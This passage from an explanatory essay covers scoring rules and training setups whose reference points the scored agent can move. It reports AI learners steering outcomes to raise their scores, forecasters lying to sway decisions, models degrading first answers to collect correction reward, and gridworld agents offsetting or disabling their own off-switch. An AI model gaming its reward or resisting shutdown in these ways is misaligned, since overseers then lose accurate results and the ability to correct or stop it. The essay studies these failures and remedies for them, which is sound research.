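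For squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the slope of the public's response multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. The optimal coin forecast reaches this limit, with a gap of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, the difference between 75 and 67.5 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.100 between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution. Sizeable errors are therefore common in the model, but because the responses were artificial, this average is not an estimate of how large errors are in practice.

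With two outcomes, a specially designed proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if you know a limit on the forecast's influence. However, such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar problem. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, also for two outcomes, in a model that includes audits. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

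### Which learners exploit the shifts they cause

These results describe a forecaster that already maximises its score, including through its influence on the outcome. Whether a learning algorithm comes to do this depends on how it is trained. In the toy tasks of Krueger and colleagues, replacing the worst performers with copies of the best led learners to make later predictions easier, and this was more common when the copying was more frequent.

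Krueger and colleagues identified two reasons why copying produced the behaviour. First, an outer loop that evaluates learners over several steps can credit them for benefits that arrive late. Second, copying had an effect even when it happened after every step, because of the same link between present and previous moves that kept the lone agent cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. To separate the two, they replaced the copying with an outer loop that only adds up rewards over time. This loop produced the behaviour only when it covered more than one step.

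They then simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, the system puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Seeing a topic at the top always makes users of the same type as that visitor more interested in it. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article appeals to them. The system is scored on how well it predicts the clicks, so its score improves if its audience becomes more predictable.

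Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with a population of 20 learners, copying the best performers every 10 steps. Over 20 trials, the population became accurate sooner, but its users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, learners from the population caused more change than ordinarily trained learners with the same accuracy. This shows that selecting for accuracy can add to the change, but not how strongly real news sites change their users, because the simulation was built so that recommendations change users.

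The proposed remedy was context swapping. There is one copy of the environment for each learner, and the learners rotate between copies, so when one learner makes the next prediction easier, a competitor gets the benefit. In the toy tasks, this reduced the behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It didn't work well on the simulated news site, perhaps because all the learners push their audiences in similar directions, so each one inherits an audience that another has already made more predictable.

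*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways a forecaster could start steering outcomes without anyone training it to. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Or it might learn from historical data, which it can't affect, and then generalise badly once people act on its predictions.

### A measured effect of search rankings

Search engines provide some of the clearest evidence outside simulations that forecasts can change what they forecast, because a result attracts more clicks simply by being at the top of the page.

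*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) quantifies this for search advertisements using an earlier study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which estimated from observational data how an advertisement's position affects clicks. Advertisements in the second slot received an average of 2.33 clicks per 100 showings, and moving to the first slot added 0.48 clicks, an increase of 21 percent. About one in six of such an advertisement's clicks in the first slot would therefore come from the higher position. A system that learned from those clicks without correcting for position would overestimate the advertisement's appeal.

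In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on organic search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranges a participant's results in the background, imitating an update to the ranking algorithm, and analysed tens of thousands of clicks. Because the rearrangement is random, differences in clicks show the effect of the arrangement itself. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik* page, the case study for this work was the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison shopping service.

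Both studies measure the power to redirect clicks. They don't test whether a ranking algorithm has learned to use that power to make its own predictions come true.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody acts on

The most direct remedy is to score a forecast only when it can't have influenced anything. A system trained this way is called a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a version in 2017 in which a random draw sometimes hides the forecast until the event is over, and only the hidden forecasts are scored. The system can't raise its score by influencing readers, because the forecasts they see in time to act on them aren't scored.

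This produces honest answers about a world without the forecast. Suppose that readers who see no forecast behave as if it were 0, so the chance of a bank run is 10 percent. The best answer is then 10 percent, but when the newspaper publishes it, the chance rises to 16 percent. Training is also inefficient. If the draw hides one forecast in a hundred, the system learns only from that one outcome, and people have to manage without that forecast.

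Another approach is to remove the uncertainty from the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the distribution it produces. In the bank example, this means penalizing the forecaster only for (q − p)², which is zero at 25 percent. One outcome isn't enough to estimate this. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, each 1 for a run and 0 for none, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) averages (q − p)². But this needs two similar banks whose customers respond independently to the same forecast, which would be hard to find.

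### Forecasts for each possible response

Boeken and colleagues also consider conditional forecasts. Suppose officials impose restrictions whenever a forecast says that Covid cases will probably rise, and the restrictions always work. A forecast of many cases then leads officials to prevent them, while a forecast of few cases leads officials to do nothing, and cases rise. Either forecast would be wrong, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be few cases with restrictions and many without.

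This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the officials' decision. If the forecast also frightens people into staying home without being told to, it still changes the result.

A forecaster can also manipulate the decision. Hudson describes Othman and Sandholm's example of a decision-maker who wants a project to succeed. Action A succeeds 50 percent of the time and action B 25 percent. The forecaster earns a logarithmic score only on its forecast for the action taken.

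If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the decision-maker chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The lie about A doesn't lower the score because nobody tries A. The forecaster scores higher because B's outcome is easier to predict, but the decision-maker has half the chance of success.

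Choosing actions at random can expose such lies, but then the decision-maker must sometimes take each one, including terrible ones. Boeken and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by combining a proper score with a payment that depends on how well the decision turns out. Their method requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome.

### Competition between forecasters

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each the difference between its own score and the average score of the others:

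payment to i = score of i − average score of the other forecasters.

For each action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast, then chooses the action that looks best. If the decision-maker switches to a more predictable action, every forecaster's score improves, so none gains an advantage over the others.

In the earlier example, suppose one of two forecasters again claims that A succeeds only 20 percent of the time. The honest rival says 50 percent, so the decision-maker still chooses A. The liar's expected payment is −0.22, compared with 0 for an honest forecast. Overstating B doesn't help either. If the liar claims that B succeeds 60 percent of the time, the decision-maker chooses B, and the liar expects to lose 0.25 to the rival.

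Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum payments guarantee this, so a scoring rule chosen for other reasons is unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts. Unlike peer prediction, the zero-sum scheme scores every forecaster against a real outcome, so the forecasters can't all profit by agreeing on something false.

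The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so its guarantee no longer applies if one knows more than the others. Hudson tested the idea only in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded a model for influencing the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but average accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision-maker did better.

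### Stopping credit for influence

Designers can also use the stop-gradient described earlier to block the part of the update that passes through the public's response or the decision-maker's choice. In Hudson's simulation, this removed learned manipulation about as well as competition between two identical copies of a model did. The two methods make almost the same update, because a change of action affects both copies' scores equally, so its effect cancels out. Competition between copies with slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suspects this is because it led the decision-maker to try more actions.

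Even when training gives a forecaster no credit for changing the outcome, the public still responds to its forecasts, and training drifts towards some self-consistent forecast, one that matches the probability it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues' original bank example has three, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the true probability that the forecast produced, any starting point below 60 percent leads to 10 and any above it leads to 90. An initial guess of 65 percent instead of 55 would therefore make a bank run very likely, although training never rewarded the forecaster for causing one.

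The block also applies only to the update that contains it, so a team that keeps the best of several forecasters can still reward influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets can have a similar effect without a stop-gradient. If each trader is too small to move the price much, no trader gains much by steering the event, and the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast.

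### Convergence without conditions

Until recently, most proofs that retraining converges required predictions to affect the data weakly and smoothly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed every condition on how predictions affect the data (the distribution map) by allowing a mixture of models. The organisation picks a model at random from those it has used, instead of deploying one final model.

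A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. The proof uses regret, which is the total loss of the models used over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard algorithms, including common forms of gradient descent, keep regret growing more slowly than T, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next data point. A public that reacts to forecasts can't be worse than such an opponent. Farina and Perdomo show that if you mix the T models equally, the expected advantage of switching to any single model is at most

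regret / T,

which shrinks towards zero.

For the event that happens only when its forecast is below ½, retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Retraining on the average of all past outcomes makes it settle around ½, through the sequence 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. The event then happens half the time, so no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the same outcomes. But each forecast is still misleading, because the event never follows a forecast of exactly 0.5 and always follows one slightly lower. Anyone who knew the rule could predict the event perfectly.

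This method can require many deployments, which are often more costly than data. A social media company might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to roughly

d × log(1/a),

where d is the number of parameters and a is the advantage from switching that the organisation is willing to tolerate. Making a ten times smaller therefore adds only a fixed number of deployments for each parameter. They also prove that, for small a, no method can do much better in the worst case. For a model with billions of parameters, however, the number would still be impossibly large.

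They also connect mixtures to the older theory. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model. When the ratio is clearly above 1, finding one can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

### Stable forecasts can still be bad

A stable model can have a higher loss than other models that would have produced different data. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier proofs that it can even have the highest loss possible. This happens in the bank example if q = 0.2 + 0.6p. The stable forecast is then 50 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.25, while announcing either 0 or 100 percent gives 0.20. The higher loss isn't a reason to abandon the stable forecast here, because no other forecast is accurate.

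A more serious problem in the loan example is that two different forecasts can both prove correct. Suppose a group of applicants would default 10 percent of the time at the ordinary interest rate and 30 percent of the time at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate whenever it predicts a risk of at least 20 percent. If the bank forecasts 10 percent, the applicants get the ordinary rate and 10 percent of them default. If it forecasts 30 percent, they get the high rate and 30 percent default. Both forecasts are stable because each matches the default rate it produces, but with the second the applicants pay more and default three times as often, and the expected squared error is 0.21 instead of 0.09.

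If the bank starts with an estimate of 25 percent, it charges the high rate, sees 30 percent of the applicants default and raises its estimate to 30. All later data confirm the new estimate. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The 2026 theorems don't help the bank leave this stable point, because regret compares models only on the data that actually appeared. To discover the better forecast, the bank would have to offer the ordinary rate to some applicants who look risky in its records.

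## Scores relative to a group average, an opponent or past performance

The bank's forecast moved its reference point by changing how borrowers behaved. Other scores compare an agent with something closer to it, such as other answers from the same model, an opponent or its own past results. The agent nearly always has some influence over these reference points. Comparison with the model's other answers, the most common of these methods in language-model training, is mostly harmless, even though this influence makes it look easy to exploit.

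### Why a group average is mostly safe

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a standard update rule for training models to reason. The model generates a group of answers to each problem, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer. The update makes above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. The average is a moving reference point, because every answer contributes to it and it rises as the model improves.

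Subtracting a number b that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the expected update unchanged, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves in general. Suppose a model is right 25 percent of the time and one parameter controls that chance. In the standard update, a right answer moves the parameter by 0.75 × (1 − b) and a wrong one by −0.25 × (0 − b). The expected movement is

0.25 × 0.75 × (1 − b) + 0.75 × (−0.25) × (0 − b) = 0.1875,

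whatever b is. A well-chosen b only makes the updates less noisy.

GRPO's average does depend slightly on the answer, because it includes that answer's own reward. If Rᵢ is the reward, n the size of the group and bᵢ the average of the other n − 1 rewards, then

Rᵢ − group average = ((n − 1)/n) × (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that scores measured against the whole group's average and scores measured against the average of the other answers differ only by a constant factor. If three of eight answers are right, a right answer scores 0.625 against the whole group and 0.714 against the others, while a wrong one scores −0.375 and −0.429. The first score is seven eighths of the second in both cases. The agent's share of the reference, k in the first worked example, is 1/n here, where n is the group size. This share makes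 the update smaller without changing its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

The model can't gain by lowering the average either. The scores in a group always add up to zero, and when an answer key sets the rewards, no answer can affect another's reward.

### Side effects of comparing within a group

As with unanimous votes, a group whose answers all earn the same reward teaches the model nothing, even if every answer is wrong. For a success rate p, the chance of such a group is

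pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, all eight attempts in a group will get the same score 66 percent of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would provide no training signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more.

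GRPO also usually divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much its rewards differ. With right-or-wrong rewards, this changes how much each problem counts. The update for a problem is a direction, from its wrong answers towards its right ones, times a multiplier:

| Right answers out of eight | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
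| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With division, a problem that the model solved once counts 66 percent as much as one it solved half the time, compared with 44 percent without division. On Big-Math, division raised the share of total weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. Division affects which problems the model learns from most, but a right answer still scores above a wrong one.

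### When answers affect one another's rewards

The guarantee no longer holds if an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group. Designers use such rewards to keep a model's answers varied. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country would, to reproduce the spread of opinion there. Each answer's reward was twice the share of people who had chosen it, minus the share of the other answers in its group that matched it.

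Suppose 60 percent of people say "yes" and 40 percent say "no", and the model gives two answers. If they match, each loses a point, and subtracting the group average cancels the loss. If they differ, "yes" scores 1.2 and "no" scores 0.8. The penalty for matching therefore never affects the update, and the model can learn only that "yes" scores higher than "no".

After training with two answers per question, the model gave the same answer at least 90 percent of the time on 97 percent of the test questions. Its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Training with groups of four or eight answers only lowered the error to 0.18. When Gao, Shi and colleagues instead credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to about 0.08 at every group size.

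They prove that subtracting the group average adds a hidden term to the incentive for each answer. In a group of n answers, this term equals −1/(n − 1) times the answer's effect on the other answers' rewards. Training therefore favours answers that lower the other answers' scores, which is steering, even though the designer asked for the opposite.

### Paying only for improvement

Suppose an agent can score anything from 0 to 10 in each round and starts at 0. Its reward is the amount by which it beats its last score, with no penalty when its score drops. An agent that scores 10 in every round earns a total reward of 10 over ten rounds. One that alternates between 10 and 0 earns 50, though its average score is half as high.

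If falls cost as much as rises earn, the trick fails, because all the intermediate scores cancel:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s₁₀ − s₉) = s₁₀ − s₀.

The alternating agent ends where it started and earns nothing, while the steady one still earns 10.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in 1998 with a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as how close the cyclist is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

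γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the value today of one point earned a step later. With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0 to 10 pays 9. Moving back costs 10 one step later, which is worth 9 today, so the round trip pays nothing. Ng and colleagues prove that adding a reward of this form never changes which policy is best. They also show that any other addition can change it unless the designer knows more about the environment.

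Their theorem covers a bonus added to a reward for the real goal. If improvement is the only reward, the total still depends on the starting score s₀, and an agent that can lower s₀ gains from doing so.

Language models that revise their own answers can lower the reference point they are scored against. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer after a challenge. A worse first answer leaves more to correct, and the researchers saw models exploit this in their own code. They therefore check that first answers don't become less accurate during training, and in the runs they report, their accuracy rose.

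Penalizing bad revisions only partly helps. The scheme in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards turning a wrong answer into a right one and heavily penalizes the reverse, but it still gives a corrected draft a bonus that a draft right from the start doesn't get. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, an earlier method that begins by rewarding only the second answer and strongly penalizing first answers that move away from the original model's. Later training improves both answers.

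### Beating a copy of yourself

A model that plays against its current self wins half its games, however skilled it is. It can still learn from them, because the update can make winning moves more common, but its win rate can't be used to tell whether it has improved. The same is true when each answer's reward is the fraction of the other answers in its group that it beats. Each win for one answer is a loss for another, so no policy can raise the average reward.

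An agent can also beat its previous version without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a first version that always plays rock loses to a second that always plays paper, which loses to a third that always plays scissors. A fourth version beats the third by always playing rock, which makes it identical to the first, even though each new version won every game against the one before. Gao, Shi and colleagues show that updates based on such comparisons need not move towards the maximum of any objective. Testing each version against several frozen opponents would reveal the cycle.

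Rating systems such as Elo in chess have a similar limit. A player with 200 more points than an opponent should score about 76 percent against them. After each game the winner gains what the loser loses, so the average rating in a closed pool never changes, and players who all improve equally keep the same ratings.

Someone who controls two players can also transfer points between them. Suppose both start at 1,500 and each game can change a rating by at most 32 points. If one player loses ten games to the other on purpose, the winner ends with about 1,610 points without having become more skilled. A developer that enters several versions of a model in the same pool could do this. Including opponents whose strength is known and constant makes the ratings more meaningful, as long as the developer doesn't control those opponents.

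### Questions that split the solver

In some training loops the opponent writes the test. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.4 when p is 0.8 and 0 when all the answers agree. The aim is to find questions at the edge of the Solver's ability.

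However, p measures agreement, and a vague question can split the Solver's answers as evenly as a hard one. Huang and colleagues train the Solver only on questions with three to seven matching answers, partly because very low agreement often means that a question is faulty. This removes questions that produce many different answers, but a question with two equally natural readings can still pass. The Solver trains with its own majority answers as labels, and the Challenger then trains against the improved Solver.

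Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 percent, but a fourth lowered it to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. To see what was changing, the researchers took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| Questions from | Labels that were right | Accuracy of the first-round Solver |
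|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 79% | 59% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 53% |
| Round 3 | 63% | 47% |

The last column tracks one unchanged Solver, so its decline comes from the questions. They probably became harder, as Huang and colleagues conclude, but they may also have become vaguer. GPT-4o answers in either case, so this test can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't show that bad labels caused the drop in the fourth round, though the researchers consider them a likely bottleneck.

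*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives similar figures for VisPlay, in which one model writes questions about images to make another model as uncertain as possible. VisPlay's label accuracy fell from 72 to 61 percent over three rounds.

Self-made labels don't always get worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled problems from an unlabelled collection, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds even as it moved on to harder problems. That method did not reward a question-writer for confusing the model. The results of *J-Zero* (2026), which also generates its own tasks, varied with the kind of label. An outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with one kind more than 60 percent of the time in every round, but with another kind only 21 percent of the time in the first round. The second kind assumed that splitting a task into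 parts gives a better response.

Some training loops add outside evidence. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's Challenger examples written by people and mixes human-made problems into the Solver's training. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes coding tasks, and running the code determines the correct answers. But when Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero on four models, R-Zero scored higher in mathematics on all four. An outside check keeps the labels accurate, but over a few rounds that may matter less than training on the subject of the test.

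### Pay that depends on colleagues

Employers have long used relative scores. In 1981, the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed contracts that pay workers by rank, like players in a tournament. Comparing workers with one another has the advantage of removing the effect of luck they share, such as a slow machine or a bad harvest, much as GRPO's average removes the effect of a problem's difficulty.

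Workers, unlike answers graded with a key, can affect one another's results. Suppose each of five workers earns £1 for every unit by which they beat the average of the other four. Making an extra unit earns £1 and spoiling a colleague's unit earns 25p, but spoiling may earn more for the same effort. The 25p corresponds to the 1/(n − 1) in GRPO's hidden term. Lazear argued in 1989 that firms should narrow pay differences where workers can harm one another, because smaller prizes make sabotage less worthwhile.

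Workers can also cooperate against the scheme. If all five make ten fewer units, everyone earns the same for less effort. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) found evidence of this among fruit pickers on a British farm that switched from relative pay to a piece rate. The average worker was at least 50 percent more productive under the piece rate. Under relative pay, pickers held back only when they could monitor one another, and they held back more when they worked beside friends.

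A worker whose target depends on their own past output can benefit from holding back without other workers' cooperation. Say an employer pays a £1,000 bonus in every year that output beats the year before. Someone who could raise output from 100 units to 120 in one year would earn one bonus that way, but 20 bonuses by adding one unit a year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because each good year raises the next target. A penalty for falls in output wouldn't prevent it, since output never falls. Total pay no longer depends only on starting and final output, because the bonus is the same for a small rise as for a large one.

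### A paper mill's electricity baseline

Grid operators sometimes pay businesses to use less electricity at busy times. They measure the reduction against an estimate of what the business would otherwise have used, usually based on its past consumption. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, took advantage of this in 2007.

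The mill generated most of its own power and bought the rest from the grid. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, paid participants for buying less than a baseline, which it first calculated from five business days of purchases. The mill followed a plan from its consultant, Competitive Energy Services:

1. On those five days, the mill turned its generator down from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. Its purchases rose to between 30 and 45 megawatts, compared with 5 to 10 in the evening. The consultant expected this to cost about $120,000.
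2. The mill then ran its generator as usual. Its purchases fell back, and the grid operator counted the difference as a reduction.
3. Almost every weekday, the mill offered further "reductions" at the lowest price allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour, and the operator nearly always accepted. Days with accepted offers didn't count towards later baselines, so the inflated one stayed in place.

The operator paid $36,193 for the first day and $3.34 million by February 2008. The mill never changed its routine to save electricity.

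The consultant argued that a mill with such variable purchases had no "normal" baseline, and that no rule forbade turning down a generator during the five days. It also pointed out that the operator had later told the mill to restore the same baseline after a breakdown. FERC replied that the operator hadn't known how the mill had produced that baseline, and that the rules only required running the mill normally. FERC called the plan fraud and fined the consultant $7.5 million. The consulting firm and its head eventually agreed to pay $1.475 million, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020). The bankrupt mill had settled for about $3.04 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013).

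Freezing the reference made the problem worse in the mill's case. The mill knew about the payments before the operator measured its baseline, so the freeze preserved a baseline the mill had already changed. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, froze a model's majority answers from before training, when nothing had yet rewarded the model for changing them.

The operator had noticed other participants doing the same. In February 2008 it raised the minimum price from $50 to about $121, so that it would reject the offers on many days and the baseline would move back towards actual consumption. But if a baseline always follows recent use, a business that makes genuine cuts lowers its baseline and loses future payments, which is the ratchet effect again. A baseline set from purchases made before the business had heard of the scheme would avoid both problems at first, but it would become less accurate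 as the business changed.

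## Penalties measured from a default outcome, and rewards learned from people

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents use baselines much like the paper mill's to discourage side effects, which are changes that the task didn't call for. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands in its way, because nothing in the reward mentions vases. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so some designers subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

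total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The baseline state is the reference point, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets the penalty for each unit of change. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase, which takes little extra time. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it can't earn its reward any other way.

### Three baselines

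Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three choices of baseline.

The simplest default outcome is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. The agent can't alter this reference, but the world also changes on its own. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't return, and the agent is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt.

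The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the agent may have a reason to undo its own work. In another test, it earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline.

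If an agent loses 1 point for each step on which the world differs from the baseline, one that keeps the vase safe for 15 steps ends with 35 points. One that collects the reward, then puts the vase back and lets it break, might lose only 3 points and end with 47. Krakovna and colleagues call this second behavior "offsetting".

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. From the next step on, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

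The starting-state baseline is fixed, and the inaction baseline changes over time but not in response to the agent. The agent can change the stepwise baseline, because each step begins from the state its earlier actions helped produce. The designers chose this kind of baseline to fix a problem caused by one the agent could not change.

### Measuring the distance

One way to measure d is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This "unreachability" is at its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

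d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0),

where R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If pushing a box into a corner leaves four of them reachable, the penalty is 0.6. If pushing it sideways leaves nine, the penalty is 0.1. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases if neither push could be exactly undone.

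Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of extra reward functions. For each one, the program compares how much the agent could earn after its action with how much it could earn after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences, divided by a scaling term:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, action) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

Qᵢ is the most the agent could earn under reward function i. These functions don't have to describe anything people value. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Their explanation is that most goals depend on the same options, so an agent that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals usually keeps them open for the right one.

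### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in worlds made of a few squares and tuned β separately for each penalty and world. Performance is 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour.

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | Only unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
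| Keep the vase safe | 0.98 | All pass | Most fail | All pass |
| Don't push the box into a corner | 0 | All but unreachability pass | All but unreachability pass | All but unreachability pass |

An agent with no penalty almost always kept the vase safe, so the penalty itself caused the offsetting. Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the starting state was lost whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect. With the inaction baseline, a few versions avoided offsetting by penalizing only irreversible losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so those agents received no penalty for it and had no reason to put the vase back.

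Turner and colleagues ran five tests, including one in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. Their full method passed all five. When they used the inaction baseline instead, the agent put the vase back on the belt. When they penalized only lost abilities, not gained ones, the agent disabled its off-switch. An agent about to be shut down gains abilities by staying on, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that.

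With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the off-switch alone in Krakovna's test but not in Turner's. The difference may come from the weight on the penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues tuned for each test. Turner and colleagues used one default weight and found that the agent left the switch alone only at higher weights.

These results are proofs of concept. The worlds were tiny, and most of the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Exact relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible in a realistic environment.

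### When the baseline absorbs the agent's own actions

A stepwise baseline can fail to penalize harm that the agent has already set in motion. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. Designers therefore simulate two futures, one in which the agent drops the vase and then does nothing, and one in which it never drops the vase. They penalize the difference between these futures when the agent drops the vase.

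This gives the agent no reason to prevent the harm later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020, posting on LessWrong as Vika) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. From the next step on, an open door is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a version in which wind from the open door will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Similarly, a car that has accelerated towards a red light will run the light by default, so the baseline provides no reason to brake.

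Offsetting is useful here, though it was harmful on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by what the agent undoes. Opening the door was only a means to completing the task, while saving the vase was its goal. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of undoing, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

One proposed remedy is to return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step on which the task stays done. In the earlier example, 3 points a step for a safe vase would outweigh the 1-point penalty. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. They object that rewards large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real damage. Some tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that earns points for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid being switched off.

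Doing nothing can also be a bad default. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty measured from that crash won't penalize the car for spilling its passenger's coffee. In a chaotic environment, an ordinary movement can eventually change the weather, so a strict penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a lenient one allows real harm. A reply to Vika's post suggests training a deliberately unambitious policy as the default, which would at least keep the car on the road.

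### Building a helper to avoid the penalty

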